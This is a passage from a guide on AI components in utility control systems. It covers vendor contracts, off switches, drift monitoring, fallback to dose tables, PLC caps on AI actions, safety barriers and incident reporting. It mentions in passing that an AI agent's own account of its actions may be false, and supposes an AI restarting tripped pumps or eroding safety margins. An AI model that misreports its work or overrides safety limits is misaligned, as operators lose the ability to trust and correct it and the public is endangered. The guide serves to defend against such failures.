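| 11 December 2027 | The main duties begin, including secure design, an SBOM, and security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years |

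The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The main duties apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after December 2027, so a utility that buys before then should write the support period into its contract. It should also ask for the software bill of materials (SBOM), because manufacturers must compile one but need not give it to customers.

Neither law requires a vendor to disclose that its model chooses poor doses during snowmelt, unless the fault is also a security problem. The AI Act partly fills this gap. Once its duties for high-risk utility systems begin in December 2027, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must correct it and inform users.

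### Terms to put in the contract

CISA and its partners list several demands that owners should make of OT vendors. The table restates them as contract terms and adds a requirement for fixed versions, which protects utilities against the silent updates described earlier.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Name every AI feature, what it can control, and the origin and location of its models | The vendor may not know what the base model learned from |
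| SBOM | Supply a current list of software components with each release | The list does not show how the model behaves |
| Notice of bad advice | Tell customers when it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take improper action | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| Use of data | Train on the utility's data only with permission, and state where it is stored | A model may retain what it has already learned |
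| Fixed version | Keep the tested version until the utility accepts another | An old version may need security patches |
| Operation without the vendor's cloud | Keep agreed functions running on site | The local version may be less capable |
| Off switch | Let operators disable the AI without the vendor's help | Whether the plant can run well without it |

A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a product, is most useful when researchers find a flaw in a common library. A utility with 30 products can search their SBOMs in minutes instead of writing to 30 vendors. But an SBOM may list only the libraries a product uses directly and omit the ones those libraries rely on.

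Models fit the SBOM format less well. CISA sets the same minimum contents for AI as for any other software, though the agencies point to G7 work on additional elements for AI systems. Until vendors adopt such elements, a buyer can ask for the name and version of each model, a digital fingerprint of its weights, the company that trained it and a summary of the training data. The engineer could use the fingerprint to detect that the weights had changed, but not to determine whether the new weights handled cloudy water better or worse.

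Requiring the vendor to notify all its customers when its model gives bad advice could do the most to stop a fault that many sites share. A warning after the first bad dose at one of the ten waterworks that use the same dosing model could protect the other nine. The contract should set a time limit, such as 24 hours for an error that could affect safety. It should not let the vendor wait until it has found the cause, because operators can work around a fault that nobody understands yet, for instance by going back to the dose table.

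A vendor can often patch a software library without changing the AI model, so a contract can fix the model version and still allow quick security patches. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to separate security updates from new functions where technically feasible. American buyers can ask for the same separation, since vendors that sell in Europe will have to provide it anyway.

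The buyer should test the last two terms before making the final payment. Engineers can disconnect the product from the internet for a day and check that the agreed functions continue. They can then try the off switch before reconnecting, because a switch that sends a request to the vendor's server would fail when operators most needed it. Turning off the AI should also leave the rest of the device working. If the switch also disables the pump controller's alarms, operators will hesitate to use it.

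Compensation protects the buyer less than any of these terms, because vendors often cap their liability at a year's fees. The dosing model costs $25,000 a year, so such a cap would cover 1.25 per cent of the $2 million loss from its worst error. The fixed dose limit in the PLC protects the utility far more than that compensation would.

### What vendors object to

Vendors can give good reasons to refuse some of these terms. A software bill of materials may help attackers find weak components, and details of training data may be trade secrets. A vendor that licenses its base model from another developer cannot disclose what that developer withholds from it. Supporting 50 customers on 20 old versions costs more than supporting them all on one, and leaves fewer engineers to fix each version when a serious flaw appears.

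A utility can compromise on several of these objections. It can keep the software bill of materials (SBOM) confidential, or have an independent assessor examine the sensitive details. It can also accept that the vendor will support only two versions, with, say, six months to move between them. Six months is long enough to repeat the earlier tests, though perhaps not to observe the system in every season.

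A vendor's duty to notify customers of bad advice is harder to define. Language models make mistakes every day, and a vendor that reported each one would send customers more notices than they could read. The contract could limit the duty to errors that recur or that could lead an operator to take a dangerous action. A vendor may still fear that a notice will be used in court as an admission, so the parties can agree that it is not one.

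Custom questionnaires are another burden, since a vendor with 500 customers may receive 500 different ones. AWS urged FERC to use existing third-party certifications, and the equipment maker Hitachi Energy asked regulators to align local rules with international standards. Certificates save work for vendors and buyers, but most cover security practices, so a certified vendor can still sell a model that performs badly in a storm.

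Vendors' weakest objection is the one to an off switch for the AI. The utility is responsible for the water or power, so it has to be able to run the plant without the vendor's consent, even if the vendor argues that its product works properly only as a whole. If a vendor will not agree to an off switch, the utility should look for another product or keep the AI away from the controls.

### What a small utility can obtain

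A town waterworks that spends $25,000 a year will rarely persuade a large software company to rewrite its standard contract. Public power utilities made the same point to FERC, and they generally have more staff and money than a small water system. A small buyer does better to ask for things the vendor can easily provide, such as a list of AI features, a place on the mailing list for fault notices, a copy of its own data in a usable format, and written instructions for turning the AI off.

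A buyer can also choose a product that suits its bargaining position. It needs fewer promises from the vendor if it chooses a simpler model that runs on site and changes only when someone installs a new file, rather than a hosted one. A connection that only sends data out, combined with limits in the plant's own PLC, gives protection that no vendor can withdraw.

Utilities that buy jointly can split the cost of an assessment and have more influence with the vendor. If a thorough assessment of one vendor costs $20,000, 40 utilities can share it for $500 each. Several groups asked FERC for a central store of vendor information, and FERC encouraged NERC to consider the idea. An error in a shared assessment would mislead all 40 buyers, so each should still test the product on its own water.

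### When a vendor or a model disappears

An AI product can stop working if the vendor goes bankrupt, a new owner closes the product line, or the base-model company retires the model it runs on. A government order could have the same effect. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Lee expects the AI industry to consolidate and advises utilities to ask vendors for warranties on data and continuity of service in case of bankruptcy or acquisition.

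A warranty from a bankrupt company may be worth little. US bankruptcy law can let a customer keep using licensed software after the vendor abandons the contract, but nobody then has to run the servers or write security patches. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that is closing down to inform the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users, but this notice does not keep the product running.

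Escrow gives more practical protection. The vendor deposits its code, model weights and instructions with an independent company, which releases them to customers if the vendor fails. The deposit needs to include each version customers run. An engineer should try to start the product from the deposit at least once, because a missing library could make the rest useless. Escrow does not help with a base model the vendor only rents, since the vendor has no copy to deposit. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem if its licence permits continued use.

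The notice a vendor must give before withdrawing a model is often too short for a control system. Suppose the waterworks needs four months to choose and buy a new dosing model, two to test it on past records, and nine to run it beside the live plant through enough storms. If the old vendor gives six months' notice, the plant has to operate without a model for the last nine of those 15 months. The waterworks can ask for longer notice of a planned withdrawal in the contract, but a vendor that goes bankrupt may give none, so engineers have to keep the dose table up to date for as long as they use the model.

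The utility also needs its records back, because past readings, the doses the model set and the corrections operators made would help train and test a replacement. If the records exist only on the vendor's servers, the utility may lose them when the vendor leaves. A monthly copy in an ordinary file format costs little and does not depend on anyone's cooperation when the contract ends.

Switching vendors may not solve the problem if the new vendor relies on the same base model. In the earlier inventory of three utilities, the waterworks and the power grid had different vendors but the same base model. If the developer withdrew that model, both utilities would lose their products in the same month, and they might compete for the same few engineers to replace those products.

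## Monitoring, fallback and stopping a spread

Once an AI component is in service, staff need to know each day whether it still works, and how to withdraw it without disturbing the plant. They also need physical barriers to contain any failure they notice too late.

### Logs and drift

CISA and its partners advise owners to list every AI component and everything that relies on one, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. For the dosing model at the river waterworks, a useful record of each decision would contain:

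- the time, from a clock that the PLC shares;
- the readings as the model received them, which may differ from those in the plant's database;
- the version of the model;
- the dose the model requested and the dose the PLC applied;
- any change an operator made, and why.

The AI also needs its own account name, so that an investigator can tell its commands from those of a person or another machine. The control system should write the log, because an AI agent's report of its own actions may be false. Storing the log costs little, because a controller that acts every four seconds makes about 7.9 million decisions a year, or about 8 gigabytes at one kilobyte each.

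To detect drift, engineers have to compare the AI's output with a measurement that would not fail along with it. A second turbidity meter on the same sample pipe could clog when the first does, but a clog would not affect a laboratory test of water taken directly from the river. For a demand forecast, the independent measurement is the next day's metered demand.

Small drifts are hard to see in single comparisons. Suppose the difference between the model's dose and the daily laboratory result averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 milligrams per litre. If the river then changes and the dose becomes 0.5 too low on average, an alarm triggered by any single difference above 1.5 would take about 44 days to go off.

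A running total, called a CUSUM chart, detects the drift faster. Each day the engineer takes the amount by which the dose fell short, subtracts 0.25 and adds the result to the total, resetting it to zero if it goes negative. Random errors mostly cancel out, but the drift adds about 0.25 a day, so the total reaches an alarm level of 2.5 in about ten days. A separate total covers doses that are too high. If each day's error is independent of the last, this method gives a false alarm roughly once a year here, about as often as the slower alarm.

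Engineers can get an earlier warning by checking whether today's readings fall outside the range of the training data. They can also count how often operators overrule the model. A rise in overruled doses from 2 to 10 per cent in a month would justify an investigation, but a low rate may only mean that nobody is checking the doses.

### When control should return

CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which a process goes back to a non-AI system. The waterworks might use these:

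| Event | What takes over |
|---|---|
| The model sends no dose for ten minutes | The dose table in the PLC |
| The PLC refuses three of the model's doses in an hour | The dose table, and the PLC calls an operator |
| Turbidity exceeds anything in the training data | An operator, using laboratory tests |
| The two turbidity meters disagree by more than a fifth | An operator, after taking a reading by hand |
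| The running total reaches its alarm level | The dose table, while the model only advises |

A fallback has to work without relying on whatever caused the AI to fail. The dose table also uses turbidity, so it would be a poor fallback when the turbidity meters disagree.

A person should decide when the AI regains control. If the PLC gave control back as soon as the meter readings matched, a loose connection in one meter could make the plant switch back and forth between AI control and the fallback all night.

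### A time budget

A time budget shows how much an AI could change before anyone stops it. Suppose a controller adjusts a battery plant's output every 4 seconds, by up to 5 MW each time, and an operator needs 3 minutes to notice a fault and stop the controller. In that time, the controller can adjust the output 45 times and move it by up to 225 MW.

A cap on the total change limits the harm even if the operator responds no faster. If the plant's PLC allows a total change of only 50 MW, the controller reaches the cap after ten actions, or 40 seconds. The PLC then holds the output and alerts the operator, so the error is still 50 MW when the operator arrives 140 seconds later.

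| Design | Change before the operator stops it | Time to make a correct 50 MW change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW every 4 seconds, no cap | 225 MW | 40 seconds |
| 1 MW every 4 seconds, no cap | 45 MW | 200 seconds |
| 5 MW every 4 seconds, 50 MW cap | 50 MW | 40 seconds |

Smaller steps protect the grid about as well as the cap but slow every correct response. The size of the cap should come from a study of the network. The city with three power lines had a margin of only 20 MW, which this controller would use up in 16 seconds.

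The PLC should measure the change from the last level that an operator confirmed. If a 50 MW cap reset every 3 minutes, the controller could move 1,000 MW in an hour. Plants that run the same controller also need a joint cap, because four plants each capped at 50 MW could move 200 MW together.

Human approval protects the grid only when there is time for it. Nobody could review 900 actions an hour, but an operator could decide on each request to exceed the cap, as long as the delay doesn't endanger the grid.

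Many organisations lack the information to work out such a budget. In a 2026 SANS Institute survey of industrial organisations, 26 per cent of the AI systems in operation could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). The AI supplier, the cloud host and the automation vendor each know their own part, but no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends limiting an AI's set-points and how fast they change, with limits much like those described earlier for the dosing model, and requiring a person to approve changes that affect safety.

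In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Nozomi sells OT security products and helped pay for the survey, but the low figure is consistent with the uncertainty SANS found.

### A safe withdrawal

When the AI stops, the equipment still needs a set-point, but holding the last value is often wrong. If a dirty meter led the dosing model to raise the dose from 20 to 26 milligrams per litre before anyone withdrew the model, holding 26 would preserve the error. The PLC should return to the last dose that an independent measurement supported, and keep adjusting the pump to the water flow.

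The right fallback depends on the equipment. A battery that holds its last command may run flat, so its output could instead fall to zero over 20 minutes while other plants take over. A pipeline valve should usually stay where it is, because closing it quickly could cause a surge. Pumps that fill a water tank can return to control by simple level switches.

The handover can also cause a jump. Many ordinary controllers add up past errors, so a small, persistent error eventually produces a large correction. Suppose such a controller is in reserve on a pipeline valve with a set-point of 50 bar, while the AI holds the pressure at 48. The reserve controller measures an error of 2 bar but has no control over the valve, so its total keeps growing until its output corresponds to a fully open valve, and the valve would swing open at handover.

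Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer. The reserve controller follows the valve's real position while it waits. When it takes over, it starts from that position and moves gradually to its own target. At the waterworks, if the model's dose is 30 and the table gives 22, the PLC can start at 30 and come down by 1 every five minutes, over 40 minutes. If the model's dose is dangerous, operators need a way to skip the gradual change.

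An operator who takes over from the AI needs to know the current value, why the AI stopped and which limits are active. Without that information, the operator may spend the available time working out what the AI was doing.

### Keeping the fallback usable

A fallback that nobody practises can fail because the dose table is out of date, a hand valve has seized, or the only person who knew the procedure has retired. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026) notes that restoring a system may depend on a licensing server or a connection to the business network. A test that leaves those connections in place would not reveal this dependence.

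CISA's CI Fortify initiative, launched in May 2026, asks operators of critical infrastructure to plan for disconnecting their OT from business and outside networks and running safely for weeks or months. Any AI that runs in a vendor's cloud would be unavailable for that whole period, so a fallback designed for a two-hour outage would not be enough. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that Matthew Rogers, the agency's control systems expert, warned at a CISA event in September that short, isolated tests can give false confidence.

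In SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), only 15 per cent of respondents said they could fully sustain critical operations in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they could partly do so, and 40 per cent did not know. SANS surveyed 696 practitioners and asked about safe production without central SCADA or similar control, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026).

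Security leaders were far more confident. In a smaller sample, all of them expected their plants to survive a complete compromise of IT, 38 per cent by running isolated control systems indefinitely and 62 per cent by running manually for a time. Leaders required IT security staff to take part in 83 per cent of exercises, but required the plant managers and front-line operators who would have to keep the plants running in only 58 per cent.

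The 15 per cent figure does not measure how many utilities could manage without AI, because the survey covered industry in general, the answers were self-assessments, and losing central control is much worse than losing a dosing model while SCADA still works. In SANS Institute's 2023 survey, 56 per cent had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation. The difference does not show a decline, because a plan to run for six hours would have counted in 2023.

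Staffing is one reason 48 hours is hard. A water utility that keeps one person at each of six remote pumping stations needs 12 people working 12-hour shifts. With exactly 12 field staff, it can manage for two days, but nobody has a day off and nobody is free to repair a burst main.

CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, but they give no measurements. Some evidence comes from medicine, where *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the fall, and running a waterworks is a different skill, but utilities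 have reason to check whether their own operators can still work without AI.

A water utility could run its plant on the dose table for one day a month, rotating the day so that every shift takes part, while the model keeps calculating doses without applying them. This would give operators practice and engineers an up-to-date comparison of the two methods. Some of those days should fall in bad weather, with a supervisor ready to step in.

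### Barriers that stop a spread

Several barriers work regardless of what started the failure. Even without access to these barriers, an AI component can weaken them by changing the conditions they were designed for.

| Barrier | How it stops a spread | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding | Relays disconnect groups of customers when frequency falls | Moving demand away from the circuits that the relays disconnect |
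| Splitting the grid | Breakers separate a failing area from the rest | Replacing local generation with cheap imports, so the area is short of power once it is alone |
| Relief valve | High pressure opens the valve and releases some liquid | Running so close to the limit that the valve opens often and wears out |
| Pump trip | A switch stops the pump at an unsafe pressure | Restarting the pump after each trip, or changing the threshold |
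| Water storage | A full tank supplies the town during repairs | Letting the tank run low to wait for cheap power |
| One-way data link | Hardware lets data out of the control network but not in | Needing a return path for its set-points |

Suppose a grid that serves 30,000 MW of demand loses 1,500 MW of generation. The first stage of load shedding disconnects circuits that normally carry 5 per cent of demand, or 1,500 MW, and the frequency stops falling. If an AI has moved car charging to other circuits, the ones disconnected may carry only 900 MW. The grid is then still 600 MW short, and the frequency keeps falling until the next stage. Grid operators therefore need to measure what each circuit carries now rather than rely on last year's survey.

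Splitting the grid has a similar weakness. An area that uses 900 MW and generates 700 MW must disconnect 200 MW of demand when it separates. If an optimiser has cut local generation to 400 MW because imports are cheap, the area must disconnect 500 MW within seconds, and may collapse. Separation can still protect the rest of the grid. When the lines between Spain and France disconnected in April 2025, almost all of the rest of Europe kept its power.

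Relief valves and pump trips can be entirely mechanical or hard-wired, which keeps them out of reach of software. Engineers size a relief valve for the largest flow they expect it to release, so they have to check its size again if an AI will run the pipeline faster. A pump trip should lock the pump out until a person resets it, because an AI that kept restarting the pump would send a new pressure wave down the line each time.

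A one-way link, or data diode, typically has a light transmitter on the control network's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back. An operator can still type bad advice from an AI outside the network into the control system, and the link gives no protection from an AI already running inside the network.

For each barrier, an engineer can calculate how much capacity would remain if the AI chose the most extreme setting it is allowed, and narrow the AI's range if too little would remain. Limits such as the minimum tank level belong in the PLC, where the AI cannot change them.

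### Responding to an incident

When an AI component misbehaves, operators should first block its commands at the PLC and start the fallback. They should leave the AI's computer running if they can, because switching it off may erase evidence in its memory. If they suspect an attack, they can then disconnect the computer from the network.

Staff also have to disconnect whatever uses the AI's output. If a false demand forecast has already reached the pumping schedule, stopping the forecasting model leaves the bad schedule in place. Staff can find the affected systems in the inventory of systems that rely on the AI. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) likewise notes that staff cannot isolate devices nobody has listed, and reports that only 21 per cent of organisations in a Honeywell survey had a complete inventory.

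*CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) reports that a July 2026 guide from CISA and allied agencies recommends building dedicated isolation points into OT in advance. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, who heads the security company Xage, argues that disconnection has limits because attackers have often moved through trusted connections long before anyone responds. Xage has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells controls that work inside the network, but the argument also applies to AI errors, since a wrong set-point stays in the PLC after the AI is disconnected.

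Staff should copy the model's weights, settings, instructions, inputs and outputs before anyone reinstalls or retrains it. At Olympic Pipe Line in 1999, a supervisor deleted the suspect database records to get the system working, and investigators could not reproduce the slowdown. Reproducing a failure is harder with a language model, because it may answer the same question differently the next time. For a hosted model, the utility should ask the vendor the same day to preserve its logs, which the vendor may otherwise delete on a fixed schedule.

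The utility should also warn others quickly, because the same model may soon make the same mistake elsewhere. It can tell the vendor and its sector's information-sharing centre, such as WaterISAC for water or the E-ISAC for electricity. A useful first warning includes the product's name and version, what it did, the conditions at the time and how to switch to the fallback.

### What to report, and to whom

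The main reporting duties depend on the sector and on whether the event was an attack:

| Who must report | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electric utilities | Uncontrolled loss of 300 MW or more of firm demand for at least 15 minutes | Department of Energy | 1 hour |
| US utilities with high- or medium-impact systems (CIP-008) | Attack that compromises or disrupts such a system | E-ISAC and CISA | 1 hour after the utility decides that the incident is reportable |
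| US pipeline companies | Release that causes a death, a hospital stay or major damage | National Response Center | 1 hour after confirmed discovery |
| US pipeline companies under TSA directives | Cybersecurity incident | CISA | 24 hours |
| US drinking-water systems | Violation or emergency with a serious short-term health risk | State regulator and customers | 24 hours |
| EU utilities under NIS2 | Significant incident, whether or not it was an attack | National authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |

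The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will add a general US duty to report cyber incidents, but that duty is not yet in force. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Reporting to CISA therefore remains voluntary for utilities that no other rule covers. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

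The Act will require covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) explains that the 2024 proposal would also make them keep related records for two years. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, but the final rule may change the scope.

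CIRCIA will probably not cover errors an AI makes without interference from an attacker. As National Law Review explains, an incident counts only if it jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". A dosing model that uses its own account to send a wrong dose has that authority. The utility may not know within 72 hours whether an attacker caused the error, so it may need to report a suspected attack and correct the report later.

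The EU's AI Act will cover some of these mistakes. Its duties for high-risk utility systems begin in December 2027. A provider will then generally have two days to report an incident in which its AI seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and utilities will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

When there has been no attack, the US rules in the table require owners to report an incident only if it causes physical harm. If the battery controller in the time budget moved 225 MW by mistake and no customer lost power, its owner would not have to report the error under any of these rules. Other utilities with the same controller would learn of it only if the owner or the vendor chose to tell them.
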